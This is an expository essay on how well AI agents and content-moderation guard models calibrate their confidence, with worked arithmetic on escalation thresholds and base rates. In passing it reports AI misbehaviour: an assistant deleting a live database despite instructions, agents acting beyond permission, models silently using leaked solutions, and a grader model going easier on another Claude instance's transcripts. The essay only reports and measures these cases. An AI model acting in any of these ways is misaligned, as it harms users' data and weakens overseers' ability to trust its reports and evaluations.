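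GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts as failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose, although it got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more with experience, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. On the ninth offer, all the models still predicted success more than half the time on average.

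Sonnet 3.5 could decline so many offers despite its inflated forecasts because it accepted only at odds well above even. Barkan and colleagues estimated this threshold for each model at each level of accumulated profit w, by finding the confidence that best separated accepted offers from declined ones. The thresholds matched nearly all the decisions. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so if u(w) is the value the model places on a profit of w,

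p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If the threshold is 70% when the profit is zero, then setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar weighs about 2.3 times as much as winning one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which is why a small drop in confidence could lead to many more refusals.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose almost rationally given their stated chances of success, and decided poorly because they overestimated those chances. The evidence for near-rational choice is a little weaker than that suggests. The equation makes each further dollar worth (1 − p)/p times the previous one, so any thresholds p between 0 and 1 produce a value function that rises with profit. The more informative result is that the models kept to a threshold at all. The models also wrote the percentage and the decision on the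 same line, which makes it easy for the two to agree.

A contract is also the simplest kind of decision, because the code either passes or fails and every failure costs a dollar, whether the program crashed or returned a wrong figure. Zhao and colleagues' theorem on equal error costs implies that one calibrated number is enough here, so the models did not need to report how they might fail.

### Confidence during long tasks, and newer models

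The third experiment ran 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported bug in a real software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and stated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its work.

All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they learned more about the task, and of ten model set-ups, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. At first this improved how well their confidence ranked the tasks, but by the later steps the ranking was worse than at the start. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

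Later models show the same problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 harder software repairs and had a second copy of each model judge the finished work. Khaitan and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates of its chances of settling open geometry conjectures with the number it settled, 9 out of 87.

| Model | Task | Average stated chance | Actual success |
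|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software repair | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repair | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repair | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

The conjectures are a harsh test because the model had picked only problems it thought it would probably settle, and this favours problems it overrates. Its confidence estimates were still useful for choosing where to spend effort. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

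When Kaddour and colleagues asked for a forecast partway through a repair, confidence fell as the work went on, whereas it rose with the Sonnet models. The difference may be that a second copy was judging unfinished work that wasn't its own. Confidence fell about as much on repairs that succeeded as on those that failed. Telling the judge to look for bugs in the finished work cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this instruction just lowered all the forecasts by a similar amount. Ordinary rescaling reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01, but with an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled forecasts can't be much more informative than giving the average success rate every time.

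Not all recent models are overconfident. In *AgentTime* (2026), Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their finished programs by an average of 20 points out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol also rated its work too high, but Claude Opus 5 usually rated its own more than 10 points too low. But on one large project, Opus 5 and Sol both estimated their scores at around 70% when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models up to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on customer service and general assistant tasks. Calibration had clearly improved in recent models, but on the assistant tasks they had become no better at telling their successes from their failures.

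### Acting or escalating when the costs are stated

An agent that doubts its answer can often pass the case to a human instead of giving up. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested when eight models do this, using records of hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments, film ratings and dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each model first predicted one of two outcomes, such as whether a guest would cancel, and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

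The right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with an escalation, as in the code-review example. If an error is four times as bad, the model should act only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. To separate the decision to act or escalate from the model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers usually supplied a hint with a known accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. They then looked for the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

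Without any stated costs, this point was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Llama 3.3 70B tended to escalate even when the hint was almost certain to be right, so its point lay beyond the top of the scale. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this point. A company that only swaps one model for another may therefore get far more escalations or far more errors.

The researchers then told two models that an error was four times as bad as escalating, and varied how much the models reasoned. The table shows how often each model made the better choice by that measure. GPT-5-mini always reasons a little, so its first two figures are both for the lowest reasoning setting.

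| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither more reasoning nor stated costs helped Qwen much alone. More reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and it used the stated costs well only when it could reason through them.

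Training helped more. After being trained on worked examples that multiplied the error rate by the cost, Qwen chose correctly almost every time, even on film ratings, which were not among its examples. But it had learned only how to do the calculation, not how reliable it was, and it still needed the hint for the accuracy. When the researchers removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of four it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

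The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without a hint. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But that average hides errors that ranged from 38 points too low on one group of loan applications to 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments.

Models do much worse when they have to supply the probability themselves and the penalty is high. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and even when told to use their confidence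 to decide.

Results improved when a simple rule, applied to the model's stated confidence, determined whether it answered. At penalties of 10 or more, the rule raised GPT-5-mini's score on the hard questions from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Always abstaining would have scored zero, so the stated confidence was still too high to be worth acting on. These results limit how far one can generalise from the contracts, where the stakes were even and the right threshold was 50%. Reasoning is also not enough by itself, since the reasoning models lost points on the hard questions too.

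### Confidence in one response and in the ability to solve a task

A language model often gives different answers to the same question, some right and some wrong, so "I will succeed" can refer to one attempt or to the model's attempts in general. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses *response calibration* for how well the model's confidence matches the correctness of a single answer. *Capability calibration* is how well its confidence matches μ, the share of correct answers it would give if asked the same question repeatedly.

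Scoring a forecast against one attempt adds μ(1 − μ) to its expected squared error. Better forecasting can't reduce this term, just as the rain forecaster couldn't reduce p(1 − p). If the model solves a problem 70% of the time (μ = 0.7), even the ideal forecast of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21. Barkan and colleagues collected forecasts of capability before each task but scored them against single attempts. This makes each forecast's score noisier, but it doesn't create overconfidence on average.

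The distinction matters most when a model may try several times. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − μ)^k, which is 76% for μ = 0.3 and four attempts. Someone who saw only one failed attempt and put μ at zero would predict 0% for any number of attempts. Yang and colleagues tested such predictions on 500 mathematics problems. For Qwen3-8B, predictions based on the result of one response had a mean squared error of 0.054 for one attempt and 0.154 for 64. A *probe*, a simple formula that estimates μ from the model's internal activity before it answers, had errors of 0.047 and 0.013. Forecasts of μ also helped divide a fixed number of attempts among problems, and for gpt-oss-20b, asking the model for a percentage worked about as well as the probe.

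Such percentages are not reliable for every model. The team asked three models for their chance of solving questions from seven datasets and estimated μ from 100 responses to each question. On competition mathematics, the squared error was 0.058 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.409 for Qwen3-8B. Random numbers would have given Qwen3-8B a lower error of 0.280. Rescaling Qwen3-8B's percentages with labelled examples reduced its error to 0.133.

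Agents seem to learn to judge their ability at a task more easily than the attempt in progress. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to forecast at every step whether it would complete a simulated household task, which reduced its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise tasks it was likely to fail from the first step, but it had trouble telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) reports the same pattern in coding agents, where tools that predict failure mostly detect how hard the problem is and how strong the model is. An alarm from such a tool is therefore a reason to reconsider giving that problem to that model, but only weak evidence that the current run has gone wrong.

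### When one failure is a crash and another deletes data

An agent's failures can differ in severity as much as the code-review company's errors did. If an agent correctly gives itself a 95% chance of tidying a company's database, the company might accept the risk if a failure would only cause a harmless crash, but refuse if one failure in five would delete customer records.

Repeated attempts make this worse. In a programming test, the user can keep the one attempt that works and discard the rest, but no one can undo a deletion. At a 1% risk per attempt, the chance of at least one deletion in 64 attempts is 47%.

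Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In their own tests, they asked each agent how confident it was and had another language model grade the severity of any rule violation. They report severity separately because an average would hide rare, serious harm. But their calibration measure counts only success and failure, so it can't show whether the agents were less confident when the harm was greater. *Incident-Arena* (2026) sorts 1,948 agent failures into classes, including changes to things the agent had no permission to touch, but it does so after the fact, from the evidence left behind.

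Other researchers account for the severity of failure in the decision and leave the agent's confidence as one number. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated agents whose actions ranged from harmless searches to irreversible changes. Safeguards could check an action, try it in a safe copy of the system or ask a human. When the safeguards focused on the actions most likely to fail, 14.75% of runs had a seriously harmful failure. When they prioritized actions by the chance of failure multiplied by its severity, 5.82% did, with the same amount of computing but nearly twice as many actions sent to a human. The researchers assumed how well each safeguard works, so the comparison shows the value of ranking actions this way but provides little evidence about real agents.

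In that simulation, each action, such as transferring money, has a fixed severity that doesn't depend on how it goes wrong. One calibrated probability per action is therefore still enough, as it was for a monitor's false alarms. It isn't enough when the same action can have either minor or serious failures.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating such failures. An agent may remember a delivery address with a confidence of 0.72, which is high enough to send printed documents there but not something valuable. The system lists the facts an action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and assigns different losses to a failed task, a wrong recipient and a broken policy. In a test with simulated tools, it allowed 44% of the proposed actions, and none of those was harmful by the researchers' measure. When every action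 was allowed, 67% were harmful. The probabilities come from a separate model trained on past cases, which uses the agent's own confidence as one of several inputs. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, also relies on a separate model, which estimates a single probability that the next action will do harm.

None of these studies measures the agent's own estimate of how likely each kind of failure is. The contract experiment could do so with a small change. The researcher could charge the agent $1 for a crash and $50 for a deletion, and ask it for the probability of each before it decides. Finding enough tasks would be harder. Barkan and colleagues made 4,608 offers to each model, but drew them from 464 different tasks. If 1% of those tasks led to a deletion, the experiment would include only about five such tasks.

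## Audits of models that flag harmful content

A moderation model usually either flags a message as harmful or lets it pass. If its confidence is calibrated separately for flags and passes, each report also gives the right probability of the other answer, because no third answer shares the remaining probability. But evaluators often pool the two verdicts, and their test sets contain a much larger share of harmful messages than ordinary traffic does.

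### A low calibration error and many missed harms

For the Safety-Flag benchmark, Hu took about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, from each of seven public safety benchmarks. The resulting set of about 1,400 items ranges from jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's safety training, to harmless questions that sound dangerous. Hu had six general language models judge every item and four guard models judge all but the set on everyday morality, which is outside their purpose.

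The table shows the five general models that Hu ranks and two of the guards. A false alarm is a harmless item that the model flags, and a miss is a harmful item that it passes. The last two columns are approximate calculations from the published error rates, not Hu's own figures, and they assume that exactly half the items are harmful.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | Right when it flags | Right when it passes |
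|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 77% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 83% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 69% | 85% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 82% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 52% | 66% |
| WildGuard 7B (guard) | 13% | 11% | 0.092 | 87% | 89% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (guard) | 4% | 50% | 0.178 | 93% | 66% |

For example, given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, OLMo flags 459 harmful and 98 harmless ones, so 459 of its 557 flags are right. It passes the other 541 harmful and 902 harmless items, so more than a third of the items it passes are harmful.

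An evaluator who chose by ECE alone would pick OLMo, which has the lowest ECE of the five ranked models but misses the most harmful items. OLMo's ECE is low partly because its average confidence is lower. It averages about 80% confidence with 68% accuracy, whereas Llama averages about 90% confidence with 54% accuracy.

OLMo's confidence is also a poor guide to which verdicts a human should review. When Hu removed the half of the items on which each model was least confident, Gemma's error rate fell from 17% to 8%, but OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%. These figures use the probabilities of the answer tokens as the measure of confidence. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. These ratings had a lower ECE than the token probabilities for all six general models but were worse at ranking their errors.

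### Grouping by the truth instead of by the verdict

Hu also reports the ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama's ECE is 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, and OLMo's is 0.310 and 0.063. These figures group items by their true label, whereas top-label calibration requires grouping them by the model's verdict. Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high ECE when items are grouped by true label.

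A hypothetical model judges 1,000 items, half of them harmful. It flags 200 with 90% confidence, of which 180 are harmful, and passes the other 800 with 60% confidence, of which 480 are harmless. Confidence matches accuracy for both verdicts, so the ordinary ECE and the top-label ECE are zero. On the 500 harmful items alone, the model is right about the 180 it flags, a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy, and wrong about the 320 it passes, a gap of 0.6. The ECE on harmful items is therefore (180 × 0.1 + 320 × 0.6) / 500 = 0.42, and the same calculation gives 0.42 for harmless items.

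The reason is that knowing the truth settles whether each verdict was right, while the model had to state its confidence without that knowledge. If a calibrated model gives F flags and S passes with the same confidence h, the harmful items among them include hF correct flags and (1 − h)S wrong passes. The difference between the number of correct verdicts and the number that the confidence implies is

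|hF − h(hF + (1 − h)S)| = h(1 − h) × |F − S|

This is zero only if the model is certain or gives both verdicts equally often at that confidence. The harmless items give the same number. A calibrated model should therefore have the same ECE in both groups on a balanced test, even if that ECE is high. The large gap between Llama's 0.030 and 0.730 does show that it leans towards flagging, but neither number shows how far to trust a flag from Llama. Anyone can calculate that from the item-level verdicts and confidences Hu has released.

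A dataset with only one kind of item causes the same problem, because its ordinary ECE is calculated only over items with the same true label. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks. None had an average ECE below 11%, and several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The worst ECE was 68.1%, for the first Llama Guard on the HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful requests. This suggests that the guard confidently passed most of them, which is alarming, but more as a finding about misses than about calibration.

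Liu and colleagues also report that the guard WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on jailbreak prompts. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items caught.) An F1 score that high requires an accuracy of at least 87%, whatever the proportion of harmful items, so overconfidence can account for at most 13 points of the ECE. The rest must be underconfidence. WildGuard apparently assigned low confidence to many attacks that it judged correctly, unlike the overconfidence that Liu and colleagues found elsewhere.

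### Confident errors

Newer guards are often better at recognising harm, but their calibration has not improved as much. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen guards on seven datasets. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but its average ECE was 13.8%. It also made many *confident errors*, wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

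LLaDA-Guard, the evaluators' own model, had the lowest ECE, 8.8%. Most guards read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in the text and measures how well it can restore them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. Its verdict is whichever assumption makes the words easier to restore. The whole text contributes to the score, so one alarming phrase is less likely to decide it.

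One of the seven datasets contains only harmless prompts, so part of the average measures false alarms. Without that dataset, LLaDA-Guard is still first with an ECE of 7.7%, but Llama Guard 3 falls from second place to fifth, behind WildGuard, Granite Guardian 5B and NemoGuard.

The ECE can also hide how extreme the errors are. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same average ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but their average log losses (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer) are 1.69 and 0.50. An error made with 90% confidence has a log loss of 2.3, compared with 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%. Llama Guard 4 must therefore make some of its mistakes with almost 100% confidence, and those would escape review at any sensible confidence threshold.

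### How the share of harmful content changes a report

In most services, far less than half of the traffic is harmful. The next table applies the error rates from Hu's balanced test to 100,000 messages of which 5% are harmful.

| | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages missed, out of 5,000 | 2,705 | 385 |
| Harmless messages flagged, out of 95,000 | 9,310 | 80,560 |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 5% |
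| Share of passes that are harmful | 3.1% | 2.6% |

OLMo's "safe" verdicts are right about 97% of the time, up from 63% in the balanced test, mainly because 95% of the messages are now safe. It still misses 54% of the harmful messages. Its flags are right only 20% of the time, down from 82%. A confidence calibrated on the balanced test would be far too low for passes and far too high for flags.

The last row also shows that the reliability of a "safe" verdict is a poor measure of how much harm gets through. The two models' "safe" verdicts are almost equally reliable, but OLMo lets through seven times as many harmful messages because it passes far more messages overall.

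The same effect appears in real traffic. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a model that flags harmful content in Polish, cites results on user messages, a few percent of which were harmful. Only 11.4% of the flags from the smallest Qwen3Guard model were right, compared with 77.7% for the Polish model Bielik Guard. The test sets in *Baszta* are 43.7% and 100% harmful, and detectors that flag broadly do well on them, so a ranking from one setting doesn't hold in the other. Some of Qwen3Guard's false alarms may be correct under its own rules, which cover kinds of content that the Polish labels leave out.

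### Setting the threshold by cost

Supporters of calibration have a good reply to all this. With two outcomes, a probability that is calibrated for each verdict on the right traffic is all that a company needs to choose its own threshold, so it doesn't have to accept the model's lean. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm and the probability of harm is p, passing the message costs 10p on average and flagging it costs 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when

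10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11

The company should therefore flag every message with more than a 9% chance of being harmful, including those that the model labels "safe" with less than 91% confidence. If a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%.

The probability has to be calibrated for the company's own traffic. Suppose a model calibrated on a balanced test gives a message a 90% chance of being harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. In traffic with 5% harmful messages, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the message's odds become 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. The same conversion turns the threshold of 1/11 into 66% on the balanced scale, so a company that applied 1/11 directly to the balanced probabilities would flag far too many messages. The conversion assumes that the share of harmful messages changes but the kinds of harmful and harmless messages don't. Lek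 and colleagues assume equal shares of harmful and harmless messages when they turn LLaDA-Guard's score into a probability, and note that developers often don't know the real ratio.

Without usable probabilities, a company can only choose between the verdicts of different models. Hu compares their costs with

R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of harmful content and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. For 5% harmful content, this gives the costs below. The last row, which Hu doesn't include, is for a company that has no moderator and passes everything.

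| Policy | A miss costs the same as a false alarm | A miss costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Flag nothing | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Hu finds that OLMo is the best of the general models when at most 5% of the content is harmful, and that higher penalties for misses favour models with fewer misses. But when misses and false alarms carry equal penalties, OLMo's total penalty is more than twice that of flagging nothing. A company with calibrated probabilities would avoid this, because it would flag only the messages that are more likely harmful than not. In the long run, acting on such probabilities leads to a total penalty no higher than that of either flagging everything or flagging nothing.

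### Why one temperature can't correct a lean

Temperature scaling looks like an easy way to get calibrated probabilities. In Hu's tests, fitting one temperature per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, all above 1, so every general model had been overconfident. Five of the six ended with an ECE of about 0.05 or less, but Llama's was still 0.118.

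With two answers, temperature scaling divides the log-odds of harm by the temperature T. Flagged messages have positive log-odds, which stay positive after the division, so their stated probability of harm stays above 50% however large T is. About 52% of Llama's flags are right on the balanced test, so T has to be large enough to bring their confidence down almost to 50%. The same T also pulls the confidence of Llama's passes towards 50%, although about 66% of those are right. In traffic with 5% harmful messages, only about 5% of Llama's flags are right, so no temperature can bring their confidence close to their accuracy.

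Correcting a guard's lean toward one verdict requires adding a constant to the log-odds as well as dividing them. A company can estimate that constant from a labelled sample of its own messages. *Contextual calibration* needs no labels. As *UniGuard* (2026) explains, this method gives the guard a meaningless input such as "N/A", measures its lean, and rescales its other outputs to cancel it. If the guard gives "N/A" an 80% chance of being unsafe, the odds are 4 to 1, so the method divides the odds for every real message by 4. A message at 90% then drops to 69%, and one at 70% drops to 37% and is no longer flagged.

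Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration worked well for judging users' prompts, while temperature scaling was better for judging models' responses. Contextual calibration cancels a guard model's preference for one label, but it doesn't account for how common harm is. A company with 5% harmful traffic would still have to adjust the model's odds to reflect that rate.

A model's lean toward flagging or not flagging can also come from the format of the question. In the standard prompt, answer A means "flag" and answer B means "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters for four models on three benchmarks, the lean reversed in four of the twelve cases. On the everyday morality items, OLMo went from missing 80% of the harmful ones to missing 2%, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. A correction fitted to one version of the prompt could therefore worsen results on another.

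### Guards that reason themselves into certainty

Because most messages are harmless, companies often set the threshold so that a guard flags only a small share of them. Overall scores are then a poor guide to how much harm the guard will catch. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that its guard and a DeepSeek model have almost the same F1 on harmful requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. When each is limited to flagging at most 5% of safe requests, the Iris guard catches 78.6% of the harmful ones and the DeepSeek model catches 46.6%. If 5% of requests were harmful, fewer than half of even the Iris guard's flags would be correct at that limit.

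*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) compared models that reason before their verdict with models that answer at once. Reasoning generally raised accuracy. But when a fine-tuned Llama model could flag at most 1% of safe items, it caught 13.8% of the harmful ones with reasoning and 40.0% without. A limit this strict requires scores that still differ among the most suspicious items, and reasoning tends to remove those differences.

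To find out why, they stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless request, it rose from 9% to 99%, and the average over many false alarms also rose steadily. By the end, the model gave its false alarms probabilities as high as those of its correct flags, so no threshold could separate them. On one set of responses, the model caught 97.4% of the harmful ones at the normal threshold, with 17.9% false alarms, but caught none when false alarms were limited to 1%. It did even worse when asked to write out its confidence, catching nothing at that limit on several datasets. Averaging the scores from the two modes kept most of the benefits of both.

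*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, whose reasoning guard put nearly all its scores at zero or one, also shows why repeated sampling is unlikely to give a better measure of the guard's uncertainty. Regenerating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of the verdicts on text, so agreement among samples would be close to 100% for nearly every message, including those the guard gets wrong. The guard that gives only a label had more useful scores, and when it declined the half of the cases with the lowest confidence, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% on the rest.

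### Several kinds of harm

Treating harm as a yes-or-no event makes these tests manageable, but it puts an insult in the same class as instructions for a weapon. Liu and colleagues test only the verdict "safe" or "unsafe" because guard models and datasets categorize harm differently. They add that a wrong verdict at this first step can let through harmful content of any category.

A model's misses can be concentrated in one category of harm. *Iris Content Guard* reports that, with one threshold for all responses, its guard caught 94.9% of the harmful responses about non-sexual dangers to children, while the next best models caught 42%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and in Hu's tests the model missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, a dataset that covers fourteen. A "safe" verdict from ShieldGemma therefore means little more than that the model found none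 of the four types in its policy.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested how well two models, Jev and Laya, identify which of Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies a sentence breaks, if any. Both models return a probability for every option and a separate confidence in the one they choose. Given only the policies, Laya flagged every sentence as a violation and picked the correct option just 6.2% of the time. Jev caught 98.2% of the violations and picked the correct option 29.4% of the time, which rose to 51.6% when it was also given five similar past decisions. A test that only separated violations from non-violations would have missed most of these errors.

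High confidence did not reliably indicate a correct answer. In a version of the test where the models saw past decisions with coded labels, Jev was right 75.8% of the time when its confidence was at least 80%, and Laya was right 27.9% of the time at that confidence. Jev was right on 51% of the sentences overall, and its confidence had a Brier score of 0.223 (lower is better), compared with 0.250 if it had always stated 51%. Laya was right on only 22%, and its confidence scored 0.214, which is worse than the 0.172 it would have scored by always stating 22%. Comparing the two models' Brier scores directly is misleading because Laya's low accuracy made a low score easier to get.

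For the choice of policy, Mazzoni and Failla check only the confidence in the chosen option, although the models return probabilities for all 42. The 3,302 test sentences average fewer than 80 per option, so a check of each option's probability would be rough at best.

### When people disagree about the right answer

No instrument can measure harm, so every calibration figure depends on someone's labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the language models it used as annotators disagreed on 10–20% of BeaverTails items, and argues that human annotators would probably disagree more. If 10% of a dataset's labels are wrong, a guard that judges every item correctly with 99% confidence will appear to be right only 90% of the time and get an ECE of 0.09. That is larger than the difference in ECE between many of the guards in these audits.

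Hu had two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 of the items. They mostly agreed with the original labels, but each disagreed with about four or five of the labels on the 25 items from the Aegis dataset. The two models almost always agreed with each other on those items, so some of a moderator's apparent errors on Aegis may be errors in the labels.

Raters can also disagree without any of them being wrong. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how people rate the severity of cyberbullying, cites a 2022 argument that the ECE is unsound when annotators disagree, because it treats the majority label as the truth. If 60% of raters find each of 100 messages harmful, the majority label is "harmful" for all of them. A guard that gives each message a 60% probability of being harmful matches the raters exactly, but by the ECE it is underconfident by 40 points. The proposed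 remedy is to compare the guard's probabilities with the distribution of human judgements. A probability of 60% then means that six in ten raters would find the message harmful, and a company that wants to remove only content that nearly everyone finds harmful can set a high threshold.

Disagreement can also help decide which messages need human review. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) keeps every rater's score for a set of hate-speech items and tests which model signals pick out the quarter on which raters disagreed most. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement among three guard models. One has three possible verdicts and the others have two each, which gives twelve combinations. The paper sorts these into five levels, from unanimously "safe" through three levels of disagreement to unanimously "unsafe". On two existing labelled datasets, the share of unsafe items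 rose with each level, for both requests and responses. When people compared pairs of items from different levels, they judged the lower-level item riskier in only about 11% of pairs.

The share of unsafe items measured at each level works like a calibrated probability and doesn't depend on any guard's stated confidence. At a threshold of 1/11, a company would flag all items at any level where more than one in eleven is unsafe, even if most guards call those items safe. The company would first have to measure the shares on its own traffic, because harmful content may be rarer there than in the two datasets.

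## What published evaluations ask for and report

A company choosing a model usually has only the results that developers and benchmark operators publish, which are mostly counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, whereas an auditor who runs a moderation model can keep every probability it produces.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, looked for calibration results in developers' reports on new models. OpenAI's GPT-4 report included calibration curves, but none of the later reports they checked, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, contained any calibration metric. Their review did not cover newer documents such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) or Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

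Some benchmarks do require a confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the model gives one answer and its confidence in that answer, between 0% and 100%. The leaderboard shows calibration error next to accuracy. Hu and colleagues note that in the original study of SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, every tested model's stated confidence was higher than its accuracy. Both benchmarks compare one number with one answer, which is enough to measure confidence calibration, but the model assigns no probability to any alternative. Little is lost on exam questions, because the wrong answers to one question are unrelated to the wrong answers to the next.

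Developers sometimes leave out even that one number when they report results. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a single score for Humanity's Last Exam, 74.2% with tools.

### Safety tests in a model report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, shows what a developer records when it tests for honesty and misbehaviour.

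| Test | What the evaluators record | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, factual questions without web access | Correct, incorrect or abstained | Correct minus incorrect answers, as a share of all questions |
| MASK, pressure to contradict its own beliefs | Whether the model contradicts itself | Share of prompts where it doesn't |
| Coding tasks with a leaked solution | Whether the model uses the solution without telling the user | Rate of silent use |
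| Automated behavioural audit | A score of up to 10 for each kind of misbehaviour | Average score |

None of the tests in the card's section on honesty and hallucinations requires the model to state a probability. The behavioural audit comes closer to measuring how bad an error is, because its scores reflect severity. But each published score is an average over about 4,100 investigations, and Anthropic explains that a lower score can mean a lower rate or severity. For example, the average rises by 0.09 whether one investigation in a hundred scores nine points higher than the rest or nine in a hundred score one point higher.

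The card gives a 95% confidence interval for each average. These intervals reflect the limited number of investigations, not the grader's confidence in any verdict, and they can't show whether the grader is consistently too lenient or too harsh. Anthropic found a small bias of this kind when it had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour. The model was more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10 when told that another instance of Claude had produced the transcript.

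The most important verdict on dangerous capabilities is Anthropic's own, given in the card's summary. Anthropic concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon (CB-1). It also concludes that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones (CB-2). Anthropic holds this judgement "with some uncertainty", which the summary doesn't quantify.

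A probability for the verdict alone would not be enough. Suppose the evaluators were 90% sure that the model is at CB-1. If the other 10% were on "below CB-1", the safeguards would at worst be stricter than necessary, but if it were on CB-2, there would be a one in ten chance that they are too weak. With only three possible verdicts, the evaluators could easily state all three probabilities. Checking their calibration would be much harder, because a developer makes such judgements a few times a year and may never learn whether they were right.

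OpenAI says in the change log of its GPT-6 Astra card that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. If n independent tests find no failures, the earlier arithmetic for rare dangers supports only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 3/n in situations like those tested.

### What the "hallucination rate" measures

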